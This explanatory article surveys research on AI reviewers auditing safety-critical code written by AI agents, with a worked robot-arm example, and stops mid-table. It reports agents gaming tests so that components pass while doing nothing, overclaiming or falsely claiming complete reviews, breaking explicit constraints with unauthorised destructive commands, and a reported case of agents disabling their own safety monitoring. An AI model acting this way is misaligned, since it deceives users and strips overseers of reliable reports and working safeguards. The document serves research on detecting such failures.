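# Using AI reviewers to audit safety-critical code written by other AI agents

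## The task of an AI code reviewer, and how it is scored

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before the change becomes part of it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspection meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, through patches posted to mailing lists, to the pull request, a proposed code change that its author submits for review with a description. The code-hosting site GitHub popularised pull requests after its launch in 2008.

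For most of that history, people both wrote and reviewed code changes. AI agents, meaning language models that can edit files and run commands, now write much of the world's new code, and other models often review it. The author model is the model or agent that wrote the code under review. The reviewer model judges that code, either by reporting defects or by accepting or rejecting the change. Its review matters most when the code is meant to prevent harm. An author model can leave a safeguard unconnected, write a rule that fails in some program states, or describe the code as safer than it is, and the reviewer model may be the only other reader.

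### From author model to merge

Suppose an agent is asked to limit a robot arm's speed. It searches the repository (all the project's files), edits a few files, perhaps runs some tests, and opens a pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, formally defines the reviewer's input as the commits (the saved steps of the work), the patch (every line the change adds, removes or alters), metadata such as the title and description, and the code as it stood before the change. The reviewer returns comments, each pairing a plain-language remark with a concrete correction.

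Reviewer models differ in how much they see beyond the patch. Most earlier tools supplied the patch and perhaps a little surrounding code, which is fast but hides how the change interacts with the rest of the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave a GPT-5 reviewer the whole repository and the ability to run code, and it caught more critical issues while raising fewer false alarms. For example, a reviewer that sees only a patch adding a speed limiter to the robot arm can't tell whether some untouched file still sends commands straight to the motor.

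The reviewer model also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes how Copilot reads the issues (written requests or bug reports) linked to a pull request, which helps with code that looks reasonable in isolation but does not match the requirements. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a competing product, explains how a team can put standing instructions in a file that every reviewing agent reads. If nobody has written down that every motor command must pass through the limiter, the reviewer model has to infer it. It may rely on the pull request's description, but the author model will often have written that too. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent's own summary and test output as testimony, and distinguishes them from the results of checks that the reviewing side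 ran itself.

In Anthropic's product, several agents read the patch and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour to remove false ones. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. By default, the system looks for bugs that would break the program in use and does not flag missing tests.

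What happens next depends on who has authority over the merge, the step at which the change joins the main program. Anthropic's reviewer never approves or blocks a change. A review that crashes or times out does not block the merge either, so a team that wants to require a completed review has to build that requirement itself. Copilot also leaves only comments by default, according to GitHub's documentation. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to enable a preview feature, off by default, that lets Copilot give an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can restrict the feature to chosen file paths, which can prevent Copilot from approving safety code if the organisation knows which files contain it.

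*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges some changes with no human review. It filters changes by their source and by a machine-learned estimate of risk, and sends the riskier ones to people. It merges the others only if a reviewer model places every part of the change in a category that Meta considers safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but the system selects low-risk changes, so this is weak evidence about how well the reviewer model finds defects. One of the safe categories is the addition of defensive programming, and the model could plausibly put a new safeguard in that category even if no code calls it.

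### How often AI reviews AI-written code

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …*). The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, and 325 of the 377 participating engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe completed it. Because respondents were describing their organisations, the 47% doesn't measure how much code is reviewed this way. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. And 74% said a human always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags, which guards against false alarms but doesn't catch defects the reviewer never flagged.

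Counts of actual pull requests are better founded, and lower. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests on public GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, using the signatures that agents leave in text and account names. Of these, 8.8% had at least one AI review, and 208,145 (about 7%) were written and reviewed by the same product. These counts are lower bounds, because the method misses agents that leave no signature. They are also counts by product, not by model, and two products can run on the same model while one product can run several. The data did not show whether a human had also reviewed the same change.

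*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines both human and AI reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough mark of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI, 10.1% only by humans, and the rest by both. AI was therefore the only recorded reviewer for about 23% of all pull requests in the set.

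Practice is changing quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. All of these counts come from public repositories. The control software of a medical device, or a company's internal monitor for its agents, is usually in a private repository, and the survey answers are almost the only evidence about those.

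### What makes code safety-critical

Engineers classify code as safety-critical by starting from the harm and working back to the software. NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the term to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if it works incorrectly or if a fault in it goes uncorrected. Software qualifies if it meets at least one of five criteria:

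- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition
- it controls or mitigates one
- it controls safety-critical functions
- it limits the damage once a hazardous event has occurred
- it detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action

Classifying code as safety-critical has to be supported by a hazard analysis of the whole system. NASA's examples come from spacecraft, such as code that deploys a solar array. This code should leave the deployment mechanism off at startup and must later issue its arm and fire commands in the right order. In an infusion pump, the code that sets the flow of a drug can contribute to an overdose, and the code that blocks a rate above the prescribed limit mitigates that hazard, so both would qualify.

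Several of the criteria cover software whose whole purpose is protection, and one item on NASA's checklist is whether the software serves as an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an unsafe action. Software that restrains AI agents has the same function, such as a filter that decides which commands an agent may execute, or a monitor that reads an agent's actions and can halt it. NASA did not write its criteria with AI agents in mind, but the filter and the monitor meet them when the agent could do serious damage. Protective code is also hard to judge from everyday use, since a pump with its dose limit disconnected still delivers ordinary doses correctly.

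### The measures

Scoring a reviewer requires knowing beforehand which changes are defective. Guo and colleagues determined this by running official test suites, which the reviewer models never saw, on patches that agents had written in response to real bug reports. One patch was for Django, a Python framework for building websites. It was supposed to make a database query option reject any value other than true or false. The patch checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False), and it included its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. It therefore failed the official test and counts as defective.

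The basic measures compare these labels with the reviewer's answers, which may be accept, reject or uncertain. The catch rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is the share of defective changes that it accepts, and the over-rejection rate is the share of acceptable changes that it rejects. The catch rate is informative only alongside the over-rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejects every change has a catch rate of 100%.

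An answer of "uncertain" counts as an abstention. Guo and colleagues keep abstentions in the denominators, so the catch and miss rates may not add up to 100%. They also report coverage, the share of changes on which the reviewer gives an answer other than "uncertain", and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's alarms that are correct. For a reviewer that gives verdicts, it is the share of rejected changes that are defective, and for one that writes comments, it is the share of comments that point to a real problem. Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of real defects found. For verdicts, recall is the same as the catch rate.

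Many products only comment, and the corresponding measure for them is the detection rate, the share of known defects that the comments identify. Pereira and colleagues compute it from pull requests that each introduced one documented bug, counting a bug as detected if at least one comment identifies it. They also report a usefulness rate, the share of all comments that either identify the known bug or make some other valid suggestion. The two rates can differ widely. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% and a detection rate of 8.1%.

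That gap is a reason to be careful with the figures that companies publish from live use, where nobody has a list of the defects the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. GitHub reports that Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures are shares of comments, reviews or pull requests, not of defects, so a catch rate can't be calculated from them.

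Commercial reviewers also lean deliberately toward precision. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall because developers stop using a noisy tool, and they give the quantity that a comment should maximise:

$$qS - V - (1-q)F$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the loss it prevents if it is correct, $V$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $F$ is the harm a false alarm does. If, for illustration, $V$ and $F$ are each 1 and $S$ is 10, a comment is worth posting once it has about an 18% chance of being right. If the bug would have disabled a dose limit and $S$ is 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. A reviewer tuned for ordinary code will therefore withhold suspicions that a safety engineer would want to see. The OpenAI reviewer accepts instructions that change the balance between missed bugs and false alarms, but someone has to write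 them.

### A worked example

Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are defective, and the reviewer catches 80% of the defective ones, wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, and never abstains.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 approved changes, 10 are defective, or about 1.2%. Without review the figure would have been 5%. The price is 95 good changes sent back, and a precision of only 30%, since 40 of the 135 rejections are justified. In general, with a share $p$ of changes defective, catch rate $c$ and over-rejection $r$, the defective share of what gets through is

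$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which varies with the author model and the task. If 20% of the changes were defective, 5.3% of those approved by the same reviewer would be defective, a higher share than among the unreviewed changes in the first case.

Abstention can lower a reviewer's miss rate while raising its measured risk. Suppose the reviewer would have approved 10 defective changes, but now answers "uncertain" on 6 of them and on 94 good changes it would also have approved. The catch rate stays at 80%, the miss rate falls from 20% to 8%, and coverage is 90%. Risk rises slightly, from 10.5% to 11%, because it counts wrong rejections and wrong approvals equally, even though wrongly approving a change to a dose limit is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. The safety gain depends on someone examining the 100 uncertain cases.

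If a second reviewer had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would catch 8 of the 10 defects that the first one passed and reject about 86 more good changes. If it had the same blind spots, it might catch none. We can't tell from their individual catch rates which case applies. Safety standards have rules about a checker's independence from the author for much the same reason.

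These figures also don't measure how severe the 10 defects are. The table would show 10 whether they were misspelt log messages or missing dose limits. A catch rate is an average over every kind of defect in the sample, so a reviewer could reach 80% by catching all the crashes and wrong calculations and none of the disconnected safeguards.

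## Three ways agent-written safety code fails

An audit of safety-critical code has to look for missing integrations, violated invariants and overclaims. In a missing integration, a safeguard exists and may work perfectly alone, but at least one path that needs it does not use it. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach, so a single reachable state where it fails is a violation. An overclaim is a statement about the code that is stronger than the code or its evidence supports.

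The following invented example contains all three failures. A robot arm works beside people and must stay below 250 mm/s while a person is near. An author model assigned to enforce this limit opens a pull request. Plus signs mark added lines, and a minus sign marks the removed line. The last file is existing code that the patch does not change.

```
limiter (new file)
+ function limit(speed):
+     if person_near:
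+         return min(speed, 240)
+     return speed

motion
- motor.set_speed(speed)
+ motor.set_speed(limit(speed))

sensor
+ every 50 ms:
+     try:
+         person_near = scanner.read()
+     on timeout:
+         log("scanner timeout, keeping last reading")

tests (new file)
+ person_near = true
+ assert limit(600) == 240
+ person_near = false
+ assert limit(600) == 600

recovery (existing file, not in the patch)
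  function recover_from_jam():
      motor.set_speed(400)
```

In the description the agent writes, "All motor commands are now limited while a person is near. Fully tested."

Each changed line looks right. The limiter's arithmetic is correct and leaves a margin of 10 mm/s. The edit to the motion file sends ordinary movements through the limiter. Catching the timeout keeps one dropped reading from crashing the controller, and holding the last value is a common way to handle a noisy sensor. The tests cover both branches of the limiter, and they pass.

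The arm can still hit someone at high speed. The recovery routine commands 400 mm/s even when a person is near. And if the scanner fails just after detecting an empty workspace, `person_near` stays false and the limiter allows any speed.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that AI-generated code is harder to review than human code. People err in many different ways, through slips, overconfidence or a misapplied rule, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice. A language model generates probable continuations, so even its faulty code looks plausible. Spinellis discusses only human reviewers and offers no measurements. But the robot-arm patch has no implausible line for any reviewer, human or AI, to find, because its faults lie in how the lines relate to each other and to a file outside the patch.

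### Missing integrations

A missing integration can occur when an agent does the obvious part of a task correctly and stops there. For example, an agent asked to add a speed limit writes a limiter and applies it at the main place where the program commands the motor. The recovery routine also calls `motor.set_speed`, but the agent would have to search for every other call to find it, and its own tests pass even if it doesn't.

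The clearest examples come from web security. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a DryRun Security experiment in which three agents each built two applications from scratch, a family allergy tracker and a multiplayer racing game. The prompts were realistic product specifications with no security guidance. In every codebase, the agents wrote a rate limiter, which stops a client from flooding the server with requests or guessing passwords endlessly, but never connected it to the application. In all three versions of the game, the agents also wrote correct login checks for ordinary web requests but did not apply them to WebSockets, the long-lived connections that carry live game data.

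Of the 30 pull requests in the experiment, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun scanned them with its own review agent, so it has an interest in a high count, and newer models have since replaced the ones the agents used. The rate limiter result is still striking because it was the same for every agent and both applications. Those codebases did contain rate limiters, so a reviewer that only checked for one would have found it.

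*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows one way that testing can encourage this failure. The researchers asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. They scored the result with 222 tests, which operated a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to these tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of them.

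In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. All but one of these runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of them, however, the agent had put at least one of four important functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration app. Sometimes the library had no version of that function. In twelve instances, across five runs, the library had a version but the app never called it.

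Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing each unused function with one that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's resizing code and all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run where the app did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The study covers one task and 18 runs, and it leaves open how common the behaviour is elsewhere. It does show that software can get a near-perfect test score even when a delivered component does nothing.

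The same disabling test would not expose the fault in the robot arm. Replacing the limiter with a function that returns the speed unchanged would alter ordinary movements, which would show only that the limiter is connected somewhere. Listing every statement that can command the motor would expose the missing integration. The example has two such statements, and only one goes through the limiter. The list may be harder to compile for a real controller, where commands can also arrive through a message queue, a manual control panel or a function chosen at runtime.

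Sometimes the agent changes a safeguard's setting rather than writing a new component, and other code overrides the change. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see all findings rated high or critical. The edit was correct, but the page's code, which the agent had not changed, sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default never applied.

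Agents can also weaken a safeguard that already works. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Violated invariants

The recovery routine also breaks the 250 mm/s rule, so the classes overlap. It counts as a missing integration because the limiter never runs on that path. The sensor timeout is a separate fault, in which the limiter runs but produces the wrong result. Connecting the recovery routine to the limiter would not fix the timeout fault.

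Let $n$ mean that a person really is near, $m$ that the variable `person_near` is true, and $v$ the commanded speed. The safety rule is

$$n \Rightarrow v < 250$$

The limiter enforces something slightly different, for the commands that pass through it:

$$m \Rightarrow v < 250$$

The second statement implies the first only if $n \Rightarrow m$, that is, if the variable is true whenever a person is near. This condition appears nowhere in the patch, and the timeout handler violates it. For example, the scanner detects an empty workspace and sets the variable to false, and then its cable fails. Two seconds later a person steps up to the arm, the program requests 600 mm/s, and the limiter allows it.

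A reviewer can find this failure by checking the value of `person_near` after a timeout and whether a person could have arrived since the last good reading. The obvious fix is to set the variable to true whenever a reading fails. This sometimes slows the arm unnecessarily, but it follows the rule. A person can still arrive between two readings, so the engineers would have to decide how long a delay is safe. An agent can easily miss these problems because the request was about a speed and a person, not the age of a sensor reading.

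Yang and colleagues describe another case in which code treated missing information as if it meant nothing needed blocking. An agent was working on a tool that restores saved coding sessions, and it had to keep sessions already associated with the main branch out of a list. It wrote the filter, and its tests passed. Under one condition, however, an earlier return statement skipped the step that collected the main-branch sessions. The filter then received no set of sessions to exclude, so it excluded nothing.

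In another case, a database needed the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. If a table's key already had the right form, the agent's code returned before checking the indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed because neither covered such a table.

Yang and colleagues found these cases by examining reports that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of the 339 faulty claims they could classify, 71 (20.9%) were promises of behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition. Because the sample includes only known errors, this figure doesn't show what share of agent-written code breaks an invariant. The studies that come closest to estimating that share each measure something else.

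*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) measures how well an agent preserves a program's rules when rewriting it. The program manages shopping malls and was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft has discontinued. Alves, who maintains it, catalogued 331 items in 12 of its features, each either a rule, such as a validation or calculation, or a database operation. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, then rewrote each feature in C# in a single session without human feedback.

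The new code matched 92% of the old behaviour for simple features, 81% for those of medium complexity and 47% for complex ones, even though the agent could read every rule in the old source code. The decline is steep, although only two features counted as complex and the figures mix rules with database operations. Safety rules that depend on timing, operating modes and several sensors are more like the complex features than the simple ones.

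Agents also break written rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and ran four models on 500 tasks. The agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied, even though most of their patches worked. They searched for the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs, despite an explicit instruction to look. Giving them the rules in a single file raised compliance by about 9 percentage points, so ignorance of the rules explains only part of the problem.

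These rules mostly concern documentation, coding style and test layout. One limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Breaking it isn't dangerous, and an agent may well follow a safety rule, such as a speed limit, more carefully. The study is more useful as evidence that reviewers shouldn't assume an agent has followed a rule just because the rule is in the repository and the patch works.

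*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) draws on 20,574 real coding sessions and extracts 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes. Some violations were minor, such as asking for confirmation after being told not to, but others involved destructive commands that nobody had authorised. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, but the share involving broken constraints grew. The data includes only violations that developers noticed, and a stale sensor reading could go unnoticed until the scanner failed.

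### Overclaims

The robot-arm description makes one claim about the code and another about the evidence. The first, "All motor commands are now limited", is false because the recovery routine sends commands that are not limited. The second is "Fully tested", but the tests set `person_near` by hand and call only `limit`, so they never involve the scanner, the motor or the recovery routine. Listing the functions that the tests run reveals this gap.

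An agent may write this description without intending to deceive. It was asked to limit all motor commands, did something toward that, and described its work by repeating the request in the past tense. Training may also contribute. Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that current training rewards favour correct code and reports that sound complete because the accuracy of a report is harder to measure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by comparing what an agent reports with the record of what it did, and an auditor can do the same.

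In many overclaims, the agent treats a real but narrow result as proof of a broader claim. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a plugin had been hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt it and tested it with a mock, a simple stand-in for the program that the plugin connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. With the real program, it hung again immediately. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a finding by Hora and Robbes that agents add mocks in 36% of the commits that touch tests, against 26% for other authors. Mocks are a normal part of testing, but a test that replaces the scanner and the motor with mocks is no evidence that the real ones are connected.

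An agent's own tests can also leave out whatever the agent left out of the program. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program that passed every test its agents had written but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Further builds exposed missing and incomplete features that took about another week to implement and debug.

The largest count of misleading pull request descriptions is by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 406 of them, or 1.7%, had descriptions that clearly mismatched the code. Nobody could read that many by hand, so Gong and colleagues used a heuristic score:

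$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, were changed, and $s_t$ measures whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A pull request scoring below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch.

To validate the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of its alarms were wrong and it missed about 45% of the clear mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%. They may not hold, because Gong and colleagues chose the 600 to cover the range of agents, tasks and scores.

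A more serious problem for safety claims is that no part of the score checks what "all" refers to in the robot-arm description. That description would probably score well, because it mentions tests and the patch adds a test file, it describes a new feature in suitable words, and it is short, like the patch. Even a perfect version of the score might not flag it. Gong and colleagues counted partially accurate descriptions as accurate when they calculated the 1.7%, and this one is partially accurate, since the limiter exists and has tests. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents make false safety claims.

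Gong and colleagues also classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or clearly wrong. The most common type, at 45.4%, was what they call phantom changes, where the description claims a change that the patch does not contain. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes. Some phantom changes may be easy to spot, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the patch isn't empty. Projects accepted only 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, against 80.0% of the others. A reviewer has much less reason to suspect a polished description of a real but incomplete safeguard.

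Checking reports claim by claim gives far higher figures. Yang and colleagues compared 435 randomly sampled work reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7%, because the reports were made to users during coding sessions and even a wrong count of files qualified as a false claim. The sessions date from early 2026, and Tang and colleagues note that nearly all the agent responses they annotated from the same source came from Claude models. Neither study reports a separate rate for claims about safety.

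Smyth and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task similar to an audit, in which they reviewed collections of files. Three of the five scenarios were code reviews, including one where the model had to decide whether a payments service was ready to release. The files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line unique to it.

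Even by that lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in just over half of those runs, and did not mention the gap in about another quarter. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. A reviewer model can overstate its work just as an author model can. If it reports that it checked every motor command, that report needs the same comparison with its log.

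AI companies also measure this behaviour and report some of the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But a low rate on code summaries does not guarantee honesty in other kinds of report. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false.

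Admissions of incomplete work seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to ask the author model to list what it did not connect, test or check. If the robot-arm agent had reported that it did not look at recovery movements, the reviewer would have known which file to open.

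## What model reviewers catch by reading code

A reading-only reviewer judges a change by reading the code, without running it. For the robot-arm patch, it would have to notice that the recovery routine bypasses the limiter and that a scanner timeout leaves an old reading in place. Both faults are visible in the code, but the reviewer can find them only if it has the right files and checks them for the right problems.

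### How a reading-only reviewer works

In the simplest design, a single pass, a program puts the pull request's title, description and patch into one prompt, and the model returns a list of problems. Pereira and colleagues prompt the model for bugs, logic errors, unhandled edge cases, security holes and performance problems, each with a file, a line and a severity, or an empty list if it finds none. A single pass over the robot-arm patch could catch the timeout fault, because the handler is among the added lines. For the missing integration, the model could at best output a question about whether any other code commands the motor.

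Self-critique adds further passes, in which the model receives the patch again with its own comments, is told to look for what it missed, and returns a revised list. Pereira and colleagues use a version called Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. They ask the model to put missed bugs first, to recheck things like state transitions and changed function calls, and to keep doubtful comments rather than delete them. Another pass may well find the stale sensor reading, but the model is still reading the same text, so it has no new information about the recovery file.

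A reviewer that can search the repository can open that file, but to find it, the reviewer has to search for every use of `motor.set_speed`, not only for uses of the new limiter. Searching for the limiter finds the motion file, where the code is correct.

Many systems then filter the reviewer's comments, and a filter can only remove findings. Suppose the reviewer correctly suspects that other code is sending commands straight to the motor, but never opened the recovery file. A filter that requires concrete evidence will remove that comment.

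Sashiko, an open-source reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), combines all of these steps. According to its documentation, a review has eleven stages. The first seven examine the change's overall goal, its agreement with the author's message, the flow of execution, the handling of memory and other resources, locking, security and hardware. The later stages merge duplicates, weigh each concern against the reasons for dismissing it, filter out false alarms, estimate severity and write the report as an email. The second stage explicitly checks for two of the three failures in safety code, missing pieces and claims that the code does not support. However, the documentation gives only an overall detection rate, not a separate rate for either failure.

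### Known bugs in real pull requests

Pereira and colleagues built the CR-Bench-v2 benchmark from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the patch that fixed the bug. Researchers normally use SWE-bench to test whether a model can write the fix, but Pereira and colleagues looked for the pull request that had introduced each bug and tested whether a reviewer would have caught it there.

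The researchers traced bugs to pull requests in three steps. First, Claude Opus 4.5 read each report and fix, and kept only the cases where a more careful review might have prevented the mistake. Next, the researchers ran `git blame`, a command that shows which saved change last touched a given line, on the lines that the fix modified. Finally, they discarded every bug that led to no pull request or to more than one. This left 584 of SWE-bench's 2,294 cases. They tested on a smaller set of 174, from the 500 SWE-bench cases that people had checked by hand. Faults in SWE-bench's tests matter little here, because their benchmark uses only the reports and the fixes.

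In one Django case, a routine for deleting a database index searched for any index on the same columns. If those columns also had a uniqueness rule, the search returned two results and the routine crashed.

Pereira and colleagues tested four models, each with a single pass and with Reflexion. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then separately classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. The table shows the average over the three judges.

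| Reviewer model | Detection rate, single pass | Detection rate, self-critique | Useful comments, single pass | Useful comments, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

Even the best reviewers missed about two thirds of the known bugs. Self-critique helped every model, though GPT-5.2's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. The ninth system, Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist, had an 8.1% detection rate and a 78.0% usefulness rate in this experiment. A developer using it would mostly see sensible comments and could easily think it was catching most of the bugs.

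The detection rates are more reliable than the usefulness rates, which vary more from judge to judge. For the same Gemini comments, the three judges' detection rates ranged from 7.5% to 8.6%, while their usefulness rates ranged from 58.1% to 98.1%. People also find usefulness hard to judge. When three experienced developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments, pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the developers' majority label on 71.7%.

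The two stronger models detected high-severity bugs more often than medium-severity ones. With self-critique, GPT-5-mini found 48.8% of the 56 high-severity bugs and 26.0% of the 105 medium-severity bugs, while GPT-5.2 found 45.8% and 27.0%. The two weaker models showed no clear difference. This is encouraging, but "high severity" here means that a core function is broken or the software is unusable in common situations. A disconnected dose limit is severe because it could harm a patient, but it breaks nothing in ordinary use, and the patch has none of the signs that make a crash stand out.

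The category closest to a missing integration covers defects in interfaces and in how components fit together. GPT-5-mini found 36.8% of these and GPT-5.2 found 29.8%, close to their overall rates, but there were only 19 such bugs. Another category, wrong or missing features, had seven bugs, of which GPT-5-mini found about one and GPT-5.2 found none. Pereira and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few cases. There may be so few because the benchmark uses `git blame` to trace the old lines that a fix modified. A fix that only adds lines modifies none, so the benchmark may have lost many of the bugs that consisted of missing code.

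A third may be too high or too low for the code that agents write today. Three things could have inflated it. The first filter removed bugs that careful review could not have prevented, and the models may have seen the public bug reports and fixes during training. People also wrote nearly all of the defective code, since the bugs predate coding agents, and human mistakes may be easier to notice than an agent's plausible omissions.

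Other factors also lower the figure. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose design Google does not disclose, the reviewers could not search the repository or run code. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, is well behind today's best. `git blame` finds the last change to a line, which is not always the change that introduced the bug. In the Django index case, the reviewer commented on newer Python syntax "used throughout this PR", so the pull request may have been a general clean-up that touched a faulty line. If so, the reviewer had little chance of finding the bug. All 174 cases also come from 11 Python projects, with 63 cases from Django alone, while the software in a pump or a robot arm is often in C or C++.

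A more recent result is similar. In October 2026, GitHub's Copilot ranked first on ReviewBench, GitHub's own benchmark for AI reviewers, finding 26% of the confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on software, took these figures from the benchmark's leaderboard. They suggest that newer products haven't solved the problem, at least at settings that favour precision. Copilot's entry used a setting called "Balanced". The figures don't show that Copilot is worse than GPT-5.2 was, because the two benchmarks contain different bugs.

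### Judging code against a written requirement

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave models an easier task than CR-Bench-v2, where reviewers had to decide for themselves what might be wrong with a large change. Jin and Chen paired each of more than 700 short programming problems from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs with one correct and one faulty solution. A model received the written requirement and a complete solution, and had to say whether the code met the requirement, with no tests to run.

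Jin and Chen tried three prompts. In the first, they asked only for a yes or a no. In the second, they also asked for an explanation, and in the third, they added a request for corrected code whenever the answer was no. The next table shows how the five models did on HumanEval with the first and third prompts.

| Reviewer model | Catch rate, yes or no only | Over-rejection, yes or no only | Catch rate, with explanation and fix | Over-rejection, with explanation and fix |
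|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
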